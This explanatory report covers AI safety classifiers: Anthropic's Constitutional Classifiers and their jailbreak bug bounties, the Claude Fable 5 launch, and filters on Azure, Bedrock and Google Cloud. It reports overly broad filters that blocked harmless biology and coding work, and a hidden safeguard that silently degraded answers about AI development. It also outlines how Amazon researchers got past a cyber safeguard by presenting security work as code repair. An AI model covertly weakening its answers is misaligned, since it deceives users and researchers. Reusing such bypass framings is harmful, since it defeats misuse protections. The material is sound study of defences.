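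For a week in February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to get a model guarded by its classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got it to answer all eight in the first five days, but four participants had done so by the end of the week, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The 339 people who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge in total. Participants had some advantages over a real attacker, since an automatic grader showed them immediately whether an answer was good enough, and Anthropic didn't fix any weaknesses during the week.

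### Where the 23.7% came from

Sharma and colleagues estimated the cost from Anthropic's public prices and a sample of 1,000 real exchanges. In an average exchange, Claude received about 19,300 tokens and wrote about 600. The input is so large because it can include earlier messages and long documents.

The prompt classifier processed all 19,300 tokens of the prompt, and the answer classifier processed the 600 tokens of the answer. About 97% of the classifiers' input was therefore user text that Claude had already processed. The classifiers were smaller and cheaper than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but processing all the text again still added 23.7% to the cost.

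A provider can therefore save money by giving most traffic a cheaper check or by reusing work the main model has already done, and the 2026 system does both.

### What Constitutional Classifiers++ changed

Cunningham and colleagues first worked on improving accuracy. The older answer classifier checked the answer without the question. "Double the amount and heat it for another hour" could be advice about soup or about a nerve agent, and a classifier can't distinguish the two without the rest of the conversation. The researchers replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which checks the prompt and then keeps checking the answer in the context of that prompt. This made the system harder to break, but the classifiers needed 50% more computation because a larger model now had to check the answers.

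To bring the cost down, they split the work into two stages. A small model screened every exchange and passed about 10% of them to a larger one, which made the decision. The small model cost about a third as much to run. If a full check by the larger model costs 1 unit, the average cost per exchange is

⅓ + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43 units.

The researchers also switched to newer models and made the software more efficient, and all the changes together cut the cost by a factor of 5.4. As in OpenAI's two-stage biology checks, a false alarm in the first stage doesn't block anyone, so the small model can flag messages more readily. Unlike OpenAI's first stage, it checks for signs of a jailbreak rather than for a topic.

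Finally, the researchers replaced the small model with a probe. Their probe is linear, which means that it multiplies each of Claude's activations by a learned weight and adds up the results:

*z* = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *b*

Here the *a*'s are the activations, the *w*'s are the weights and *b* is a constant. If *z* is positive, the exchange is probably harmful; if it is negative, the exchange is probably harmless. Claude has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Using Google's open Gemma models as an example, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

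Like the older answer classifier, the probe has to judge an answer before it is complete. If training weighted every token equally, and a harmful answer and a harmless one opened with the same innocent sentence, the probe would learn to give that sentence an intermediate score. The researchers therefore weighted each token in proportion to e^*z*, where *z* is its score, so a token with a score of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. Training then barely penalizes the probe for giving the innocent opening a low score, but heavily penalizes a confident false alarm. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word wouldn't trigger a block.

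In the final system, the probe watches every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores:

*z*(final) = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier)

Suppose the probe gives an exchange a score of 2, which corresponds to an 88% probability of harm, and the classifier gives it −4, or about 2%. The combined score is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, or about 33%. The classifier's low score outweighs the probe's high one, so the exchange would probably continue.

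Combining the scores works well because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. Two classifiers' scores were more alike, so averaging them helped less. Adding the classifier's score to the probe's may matter most to scientists, because the probe alone flagged more harmless scientific requests.

### How the versions compare

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to at least six of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

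| System | Computing cost, compared with the older design | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Rate per 1,000 attempts | Share of real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, with separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
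| Final system, with probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The cost column compares the classifiers with each other, so 3.5% isn't the amount added to the cost of running Claude. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that amount as roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4. The two figures are fairly consistent, since the original classifiers added 23.7%, and 3.5% of that is about 0.8%.

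The reduction in running cost is large and easy to believe. The evidence on robustness is weaker because testers found so few vulnerabilities. At the two-stage system's rate, the 198,000 attempts on the final system would have produced between one and two vulnerabilities, so finding only one doesn't show that the probe made it safer. The systems are also harder to compare because they guarded different Claude models, and the researchers changed the payments and half the questions along the way. Combining the results for the three newer systems is more informative. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the older design's rate, which suggests that judging the answer together with the question did help.

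No participant in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours. But experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

In October 2026, Anthropic reported that it had built an automated system for attacking its own biological weapons classifiers. It compared the system's results with those of its bug bounties on eight questions and three generations of classifiers. The system beat the best human attempt in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties took weeks or months. Anthropic can use these results to strengthen the classifiers, but they also mean that hours of human testing are a poor guide to how long a classifier would withstand an attacker with similar tools.

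### Why the older system has two refusal figures

The table lists a refusal rate of 0.073% for the older design, but Sharma and colleagues reported 0.38%. Cunningham and colleagues don't explain the difference, but it is probably because the two figures come from different systems measured in different ways.

| | 0.38% | 0.073% |
|---|---|---|
| System | Original classifiers, for chemical weapons | A later version of the same design, for CBRN weapons |
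| Threshold | Up to 0.5 points more refusals on WildChat conversations | 0.1% refusals on WildChat |
| What the figure counts | Extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations | Share of individual queries refused |
| When measured | Before deployment | First week of deployment |

Both teams set their thresholds using WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The later team allowed far fewer refusals on WildChat, so its classifier's lower refusal rate in real use is unsurprising.

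It may also matter whether refusals are counted per query or per conversation, since a classifier has more chances to make a mistake in a long conversation. If each query independently had a 0.073% chance of refusal, a five-query conversation would have about a 0.36% chance of at least one refusal. Real conversations vary in length and the errors may not be independent, so this calculation doesn't prove that the figures agree.

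Anthropic's announcement describes the final system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original, based on the 0.38% figure. Compared with the 0.073% in the researchers' own table, the drop is about 32%, and the final system refuses slightly more than the two-stage system did. Anthropic also calls the 0.05% refusals of harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries that the system flagged, some of which may have been real attempts to get help with weapons.

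Either way, the rate is low. It amounts to one query in 2,000, or 500 in every million.

### Why Anthropic makes them compulsory

Anthropic's classifiers come from its safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The version in force in May 2025 allowed the company to release models that had passed certain capability thresholds only with a stronger set of protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). One threshold covered models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

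Claude Opus 4 was the first model released with these protections. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic hadn't confirmed Opus 4 had passed the threshold but could no longer rule it out. Opus 4 did clearly better than earlier models on tests related to CBRN weapons, while Claude Sonnet 4 improved more modestly and stayed well below the threshold. Google and OpenAI later used similar reasoning for Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-5.

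The policy required safeguards that could withstand persistent misuse, and Anthropic chose classifiers as the main one. Making them optional would have largely defeated that purpose, because anyone planning an attack could open a developer account and turn them off.

The policy also explains why Anthropic worries so much about universal jailbreaks. Like OpenAI, it expects anyone building a weapon to need repeated help. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a process of 50 steps, all of which have to succeed. They assume that an unguarded model gives the attacker a 95% chance at each step. Based on their most successful participant, they assume that an attacker facing the classifiers would get full help with 60% of the steps and partial help, worth a 50% chance, with the rest. The average chance per step is then

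0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.77.

Over 50 steps, the chance of success falls from about 8% (0.95⁵⁰) to about two in a million (0.77⁵⁰). Real attackers can repeat a failed step, so the true effect would be much smaller. But the example shows how a classifier that often fails on single questions could prevent most complete projects.

This reasoning justifies only a narrow filter. Anthropic said in 2025 that the ASL-3 measures weren't meant to address problems unrelated to CBRN weapons, or to hide single facts that anyone can look up. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons. Anthropic built a separate nuclear classifier with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which supplied a list of warning signs to help distinguish weapons work from questions about nuclear energy or medicine.

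### What the current policy requires

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February of that year and had amended it four times by July. In the July version, the relevant threshold covers chemical and biological weapons and no longer mentions radiological or nuclear ones. For models that cross this threshold, Anthropic plans to keep classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers". It also plans to keep bug bounties and other checks for jailbreaks, as well as exemptions for trusted users.

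A higher threshold covers models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new kinds of chemical or biological weapons. If a model reached it, Anthropic would apply protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses, so the classifiers would probably affect more legitimate research.

The commitment sets a minimum for robustness, but it doesn't limit how many harmless requests the classifiers may block. Its benchmark for new classifiers is the 2025 ones, which becomes less reassuring as attackers get better tools. Anthropic says it will keep adapting its defences but can't guarantee how well they will work against future attackers. The policy is voluntary, so the company could change the commitment, although it has promised to publish any new version by the day it takes effect.

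### Which models and customers are covered

Only some Claude models have these classifiers. Opus 4 had them from its release, but Sonnet 4 did not. They spread to the cheaper Sonnet line as it became more capable, and Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* confirms that Sonnet 4.5 has them. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report still listed separate protections for models below ASL-3. Fable 5 has broader classifiers and, according to Anthropic, falls back to Opus 5 on dual-use biology requests.

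The classifiers may block Sonnet 4.5 requests that have nothing to do with weapons. Anthropic warns that encoded data can trigger a block, and this includes the long strings of letters and numbers that programmers use to identify versions of their code. Long, complicated system instructions can also trigger one. Anthropic advises developers to simplify these instructions or retry the request on Sonnet 4.

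Organisations with a legitimate need can apply for an exemption, but only from certain classifier actions. In its 2025 ASL-3 report, Anthropic said it would consider organisations it already had a relationship with, after checking that they were genuine, had basic security and had followed its rules in the past. Anthropic continues to monitor approved customers' use and can turn the classifiers back on. A vaccine company could qualify much more easily than an independent researcher with no history as a customer.

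Anthropic also accidentally left its classifiers off from May 2025 until April 2026 on the platforms where contractors test and rate Claude's answers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). An internal setting had turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms, and outside vendors, some with weak screening, had vetted them.

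Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to search the conversations, and it marked 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company still concluded that it probably had other gaps it didn't know about.

The fault was in the software around the classifiers, so better classifiers wouldn't have prevented this. Sharma and colleagues had a similar but smaller problem during their bug bounty, when an error let participants see up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer.

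### Who moderates everything else?

The Constitutional Classifiers can't replace OpenAI's moderation tool. They don't give developers scores for harassment, hate or sexual content, and their constitution is written so that they ignore most subjects they weren't built to screen. A developer who runs a children's forum on Claude can rely on the model's training to keep Claude's answers polite, but needs another way to screen what the children write to each other.

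As of 2025, Anthropic had no separate moderation endpoint. Its developer documentation instead included a guide to using Claude to moderate content. Google similarly suggests using a cheaper Gemini model as a filter.

The forum could use this method to forbid sharing phone numbers or naming a school, neither of which is among OpenAI's 13 categories. But it would have to pay for each check, whereas OpenAI's endpoint is free. Developers can also use that endpoint or another company's filter alongside Claude, though this means sending their users' messages to a second provider.

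## What happened when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 behind broad classifiers?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers that blocked almost all biology questions and many harmless cybersecurity ones. Anthropic accepted this many false positives to release the model sooner. By 1 July it had apologised for a hidden restriction, withdrawn the model under a US government order and brought it back with a stricter cyber classifier. It then began to narrow the filters. Most blocked requests could still get an answer from a weaker Claude model, so the false positives disrupted users less than refusals would have. But Fable was still unsuitable for professional biology research at the end of the year.

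### Two versions of one model

In April, Anthropic had given an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected cyber defenders and makers of critical software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. It limited access because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic hoped to offer similar abilities to everyone once it had safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse, and in June it said it had them. It released Fable 5 to the public and gave Glasswing partners Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model without the cyber safeguards.

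Fable's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's answers. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, whereas Anthropic's narrower weapons classifiers had refused about one query in 2,000. These rates aren't directly comparable because a session can contain many queries, but Fable's classifiers clearly caught much more ordinary work. The rate also varied widely between users, so a biologist could see a block in almost every session while a novelist might never see one.

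Anthropic blocked most of biology, instead of only questions about weapons, because it was worried about well-resourced attackers doing dangerous research and because its models had become better at practical science. In one test, Mythos-class models predicted how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a simple virus used to deliver gene therapies. They did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic hadn't trained them for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus, so the result is a reason for caution. But it doesn't prove that Fable could help build a weapon, because Anthropic notes that shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting.

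### The safety margin

Anthropic's term "safety margin" refers to requests that it blocks even though it expects them to be harmless. In effect, it sets a low threshold for blocking, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. It made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In July, Anthropic published the four categories that its cyber classifiers are meant to distinguish.

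| Category | Examples | What Anthropic intended for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, spyware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised simulated attacks), writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't | Block until it can limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
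| Benign | Debugging, writing secure code, installing patches, investigating an attack | Allow |

Most of the safety margin covers low-risk requests, though it also catches some benign ones. The margin gives some protection against jailbreaks, because an attacker who slightly disguises a request may get through, but probably only to low-risk work, such as finding a flaw that a free scanner would also find. Getting a working exploit requires a much better disguise. This protection burdens people whose normal work falls inside the margin.

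Pre-launch tests suggested that the cyber classifiers were hard to bypass. Participants in a bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. An outside partner sent Fable harmful requests in single messages, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable complied with none of them. However, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak during a brief first round of testing.

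### Where blocked requests go, and who pays

At launch, Opus 4.8 answered the requests that Fable's classifiers blocked. Anthropic has since released Opus 5, and according to its help page, the fallback model now depends on the subject of the request.

| Subject of the blocked request | Fallback model | Does Anthropic charge for a block before any output? |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, chemistry and life sciences | Opus 5 | Yes |
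| Frontier LLM development | Opus 5 | Yes |
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | No |
| Attempts to extract Claude's reasoning | None | Yes, if the distillation classifier blocks it |

Opus 5 can answer many biology questions well but would give a malicious user less help than Fable. Anthropic doesn't explain why cyber requests go to the older Opus 4.8, though an older model is presumably less useful to a hacker. Both Opus models have their own safeguards and may block the request again.

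After Anthropic's apps automatically switch a conversation to Opus, it stays on Opus. A user who switches back to Fable may trigger the same block, because the original request is still part of the conversation.

Developers using the API have to ask for fallback in every request. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic's launch-day guide for developers, warns that no setting turns it on for a whole account (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026). A "try again" button that builds its own request can easily leave fallback out, and the user then gets a refusal. Anthropic doesn't say why the API works differently from its own apps. One plausible reason is that Anthropic can tell users of its apps which model answered, while an outside developer's software may depend on one model's price or output format and could break if the model changed unexpectedly. The change could also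 corrupt the developer's records, for example by crediting Fable with answers that Opus wrote.

At launch, Anthropic didn't charge for requests that the classifier blocked before Fable wrote anything. It now charges for them in every area except cybersecurity, to make coordinated attacks on its safeguards more expensive. At Fable 5's price of $10 per million input tokens, a blocked request of 20,000 tokens costs about $0.20, so an attacker who sends 100,000 of them pays about $20,000. If the classifier mistakenly blocks a student's harmless biology question, the student also pays for the blocked request, and then pays again for the Opus answer. Anthropic says it chose to charge in these areas because their false positive rates were the lowest as of September 2026.

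If a classifier blocks an answer partway through, the customer pays for the input and the text written so far. Fable can cache text it has already processed, which makes the next request cheaper, but Opus can't use that cache, so switching to Opus can add another cost. Storing the text again would normally cost 1.25 or 2 times the ordinary input price, but a credit Anthropic introduced at launch reduces this to a tenth of the ordinary price. For a stored conversation of 20,000 tokens, the customer pays the price of 2,000 ordinary input tokens instead of 25,000 or 40,000.

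### Complaints about harmless questions

The day after the launch, a journalist asked Fable "What is protein?" and the question triggered a switch to Opus, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Fable was answering it normally by the time the article appeared. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

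Scientists had particular reason to be disappointed, because the impressive results in drug design and molecular biology in Anthropic's launch announcement came from Mythos 5, which few people could use. Fable passed most questions on those subjects to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic had predicted these complaints. It told customers at launch that the filters were stricter than it would like and that it would reduce false positives over time, but it did not prepare them for a restriction they couldn't see.

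### The hidden safeguard

Anthropic had also limited Fable's help with frontier LLM development, which includes building the systems used to train large models. When Fable's safeguards detected such a request, they made its answer less useful without telling the user. Anthropic disclosed this on page 13 of a 319-page system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

Anthropic was worried about speeding up other AI developers that might lack comparable safeguards, according to a system card passage quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Nathan Lambert, the researcher who writes that newsletter, called the policy "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolies. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI,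 objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for the same research.

Anthropic apologised on 10 June and agreed to make the safeguard visible. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation for hiding the safeguard. Anthropic said that users can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a request until it succeeds, so a visible safeguard has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one could be narrower and cause very few false positives, which let the company release the model quickly.

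This argument has some merit, since an attacker who can't tell when a safeguard has acted will struggle to get round it. But the 0.03% figure leaves out much of the harm. Anyone who got a poor answer about machine learning could now suspect that the safeguard had weakened it, and a researcher measuring Fable's abilities might underestimate them. Developers also couldn't use fallback, because their applications received no refusal to trigger it.

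Anthropic now openly sends flagged requests to an Opus model. It warned that the change might cause more false positives. Willison welcomed the visibility but thought Anthropic should drop the restriction.

### The export controls

On 12 June, three days after the launch, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone.

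The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got past one of Fable's cyber safeguards. They presented security work as ordinary code repair, and Fable identified several software flaws that it should have declined to look for. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) plays down the danger of the bypass. The company found that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic therefore classed the bypass as minor, because it reached only into the safety margin.

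Katie Moussouris, an outside expert who runs Luta Security, reviewed the Amazon report and agreed, though her review isn't fully independent because Anthropic requested it. She argued that defenders need AI to repair code and that any attempt to block this "would only weaken the model for defense" (Kahn, 2026, *‘Fix this code’*). About 100 security professionals, including staff at Anthropic's competitor Google, signed an open letter calling for the government to lift the controls. They also wrote that Fable's cyber protections had been so aggressive that colleagues joked about them on launch day.

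The government gave a different account. In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. At a later congressional hearing, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, would not confirm reports that Amazon's chief executive had raised the problem with the White House. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global's coverage of the hearing (2026) includes no technical findings from that evaluation.

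Without those findings, outsiders can't properly compare the two accounts. Anthropic's tests are specific and other companies could repeat them, but the tests cover only the flaws in the Amazon report. Officials may have worried that a similar technique would unlock more of what Mythos can do. But a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable before its release and approved it. Anthropic also says that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) considers both the original and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Anthropic doesn't say when CAISI reached that view, and it may have been after the order.

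Lawyers questioned whether the government had the power to do this. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department had long held that remote use of software is not an export. Fable's users send requests to Anthropic's servers and never receive the model itself. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

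### The new classifier

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. Roughly as Moussouris had warned, it also wrongly flags more requests during routine coding and debugging, which Anthropic itself categorizes as benign.

If Anthropic was right that the bypass gave attackers nothing new, blocking it did little for security. The new classifier may have been more useful for restoring trust with the government. But officials gave broader reasons for lifting the controls. In the letter of 30 June, the Commerce Department cited Anthropic's commitments to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use and work with the government on future releases, according to Cyber Security News (2026). The department had also reassessed the risk that the models would reach the wrong users.

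The government let some trusted US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days.

Anthropic then proposed a scale for rating cyber jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The rating depends on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily others could find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing scores 0 regardless of the other factors. On Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass would presumably score 0. A shared scale would have helped in June, when Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to judge the bypass. But Anthropic drafted this one after the dispute, and comparing a jailbreak with what other models can do favours the argument it had just made.

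### Narrowing the filters

On 6 August, Anthropic replaced Fable's biology classifier. It had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier on new examples. Anthropic reports that biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests. People could ask about symptoms, lab results and school biology with far fewer interruptions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5.

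This improvement also shows how broad the original filter was. Suppose the old classifier caused 100 fallbacks and the new one causes 15 on the same requests. If the new one still catches everything Anthropic wants to block, at least 85 of the original 100 were unnecessary by Anthropic's later standard. This calculation works only if the 85% reduction applies to biology fallbacks in general, as Anthropic said in August. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* applies the figure only to harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests, without giving a rate.

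With the next version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic relaxed the cyber filters too. It expected users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to see about 60% fewer interruptions per session, partly because Anthropic now allowed Fable to search for software flaws. The government had taken Fable offline in June after researchers tricked it into doing that. Fable still hands over requests to write exploits or carry out penetration tests.

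### Verified users and stored data

Anthropic runs two programmes for specialists whose work the filters block. The Cyber Verification Program originally covered Opus and Sonnet models with looser cyber safeguards. Security teams can now also apply through it for Mythos 5.2, the specialist version of Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government, loosens only the biology safeguards for professional researchers.

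Biologists waited longer for access than Anthropic had suggested. At the June launch, it said some researchers would get access within weeks, but in August it was still promising to create a way for them to get it. It announced the first participants alongside Fable 5.1. Access to Mythos 5.1 was at first limited to US organisations, so a vaccine laboratory elsewhere had to keep using Opus.

Anthropic also began storing all requests and answers on Mythos-class models, including Fable, for 30 days, even for business customers who used Claude through another company's cloud. It wanted the records to detect attacks spread over many requests and to find false positives. Anthropic promised not to train models on the data, to log every time an employee looked at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. A hospital or law firm with strict confidentiality rules might still have been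 unable to use Fable on those terms.

Anthropic later relaxed the 30-day retention rule. It planned to introduce a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in stages from autumn 2026. Under this system, customers keep the records in cloud storage they control, automated checks run there, and the customer's own staff do any human review by default. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 with zero data retention. The 30-day rule remains the default for Mythos 5.2, but eligible members of the cyber programme who already had a zero-data-retention agreement can keep it.

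### Was the early release worth the blocked requests?

Anthropic says that waiting for better classifiers would have delayed Fable by "weeks or months", and the dates support this. The improved biology classifier arrived 58 days after launch. Fable was offline for 19 of those days, so the early release gave most users about 40 extra days with the model. Nobody outside Anthropic can check whether the company could have built the classifier sooner by starting earlier or assigning more people.

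Fallback strengthens Anthropic's case. If the company had held Fable back until August, a biologist would have spent June and July using Opus. With the early release, the biologist still got Opus for biology but could use Fable for everything else. Compared with a delay, blocked users lost little apart from interruptions, occasional extra charges and refusals in applications whose developers hadn't set up fallback.

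If Anthropic had released Fable behind narrower filters, such as the weapons classifiers on earlier models, biologists could have used it for most of their work from the start. Whether that would have been safe depends on how much Fable could help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic says its assessments showed that the help could be significant, and if so, inconveniencing biologists for two months was reasonable. The case for broad classifiers is weaker in cybersecurity, where Anthropic itself argued that much of what it blocked was low-risk work that other companies' models would do anyway.

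The safeguards still interfered with some harmless tasks after the launch. Anthropic's coding test results for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 give a rough measure of this, since the two are the same model with different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8%, so the stricter safeguards probably lowered Fable's score by about five percentage points on tasks that weren't real attacks.

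## Who runs the filter on cloud platforms and open-weight models?

Many developers buy access to a model from a cloud company that didn't build it, and that company may add its own filters. An OpenAI model bought from Microsoft comes with a filter for ordinary offensive content, whereas on Amazon's platform the developer has to add one. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), whoever runs the model decides whether to filter it. The makers of open models can still publish classifiers for others to use, or try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data.

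### Azure's filters are on by default

Azure's default filters block prompts and answers rated medium or high for hate, sexual content, violence or self-harm. Microsoft lists historical references to the Holocaust as medium violence even when they don't glorify it, so the default could block a history lesson. Any customer can set the filter to block only high-rated text, but that would also let through Microsoft's example of medium violence, which is advice to kill a stranger in another city. The developer would then depend on the model's training to refuse such requests.

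Microsoft trained and tested these text classifiers in eight languages, including English, Spanish and Chinese, and warns that quality may vary in others. A developer whose users write in another language, such as Swahili, should test the filters before relying on them.

By default, Azure also checks prompts for jailbreaks and answers for protected text and code. Any customer can turn these checks off, according to Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry* (February 2025 version). Some have to stay on for the customer to remain covered by Microsoft's Customer Copyright Commitment, a promise to defend customers against certain copyright claims.

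Customers need Microsoft's approval to turn off the four main filters. Microsoft's *Content filtering in Azure AI Studio* says approved customers can turn them off partly or fully, or choose "annotate only", which returns ratings without blocking, much like Gemini's BLOCK_NONE. But only "managed customers", who work directly with a Microsoft account team, can apply for full control, and as of December 2025 Microsoft wasn't accepting new ones. Microsoft's June 2026 documentation describes all its safety policies as configurable. This is true of the thresholds, but it doesn't show that Microsoft has dropped the approval rule.

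This matters most to companies that moderate content. Google advises them to turn off Gemini's adjustable filters, but a new company on Azure may be unable to do the same. Even with every threshold set to high, the filters would still block the most abusive posts, which are the ones the company most needs to assess.

Customers can't avoid the rule by deleting their settings either. When a developer removes a custom guardrail (Microsoft's term for a set of filter controls) from a model, Azure restores the default.

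The default filter comes with the platform, so Microsoft also applies it to non-OpenAI models in its catalogue when customers use them through what it calls serverless API deployments. Microsoft is testing two more checks for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with outside tools. One examines what the agent is about to send to a tool, and the other examines what the tool returns. The second could catch hostile instructions hidden in a web page, which a check on the user's message would miss.

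### Bedrock filters what the customer asks it to

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells many companies' models through a platform called Bedrock. The platform's main filtering tool is Bedrock Guardrails. The customer creates a guardrail and chooses what it should block. The guardrail runs only on requests in which the customer refers to it.

AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists six content categories: hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and prompt attacks. The customer sets the filter strength for each. A guardrail can also block chosen words and topics, mask personal details, and check whether an answer agrees with its source documents. A bank could use a guardrail to block questions about illegal investment schemes, which Gemini's adjustable categories don't specifically cover.

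AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes what happens to a request:

1. The guardrail checks the prompt against all the customer's rules at the same time, to save time.
2. If the prompt breaks a rule, the user gets a message that the customer wrote in advance, and Bedrock discards the model's work.
3. If the prompt passes, the guardrail checks the model's answer.
4. If the answer breaks a rule, Bedrock replaces it with the prepared message or masks the sensitive details.

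AWS charges for each guardrail check. When a guardrail blocks a prompt, the customer pays for that check but not for the model. When it blocks an answer, the customer pays for the prompt check, the answer check and the model's answer. Blocking bad prompts before they reach the model can therefore save money.

Guardrails don't check the reasoning that some models write before their final answer. An application that shows this reasoning to users could display text that the guardrail would have blocked in the answer.

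Unlike Google, whose filters are adjustable, AWS automatically updates the classifiers behind its guardrails. These updates can protect customers against new attacks without any work on their part, but a guardrail that passed a company's tests in March may behave differently in June. AWS advises customers to keep testing.

Some of Bedrock's protection doesn't depend on guardrails. *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says AWS looks for apparent CSAM in images that customers send or models produce. AWS may block the request, review the image and report it to the authorities. It may also suspend customers who break its rules or don't answer its questions.

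A Bedrock customer who has never created a guardrail can still receive the message "This content has been blocked by our content filters". AWS's *This content has been blocked by our content filters on Amazon Bedrock* attributes refusals to several layers, including the model's training, its maker's rules and Bedrock's own protections. These refusals can affect police analysts who review threats and hospitals that process notes about patients in crisis. AWS suggests that such customers check whether the model's maker permits their work, then test several models on realistic examples. For some of them, the practical solution is to switch models, because they can't adjust the filter that blocks them.

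### One Claude model on three clouds

Anthropic's safeguards still apply when another company sells Claude, but the seller can add more. Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes a classifier, separate from Anthropic's filters, that checks requests to every Claude model Google hosts for suspected CSAM. It checks only images in the request, which makes sense because Claude answers in text. Google doesn't mention a setting to turn it off.

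When this classifier blocks a request, Google returns HTTP status code 200, which normally means success. The reason, "PROHIBITED_CONTENT", appears in the body of the response. An application that checks only the status code would treat the block as a normal but empty answer. One of Google's two sample responses misspells the reason as "PROHIBTED_CONTENT", so code that uses this spelling might fail to detect a block.

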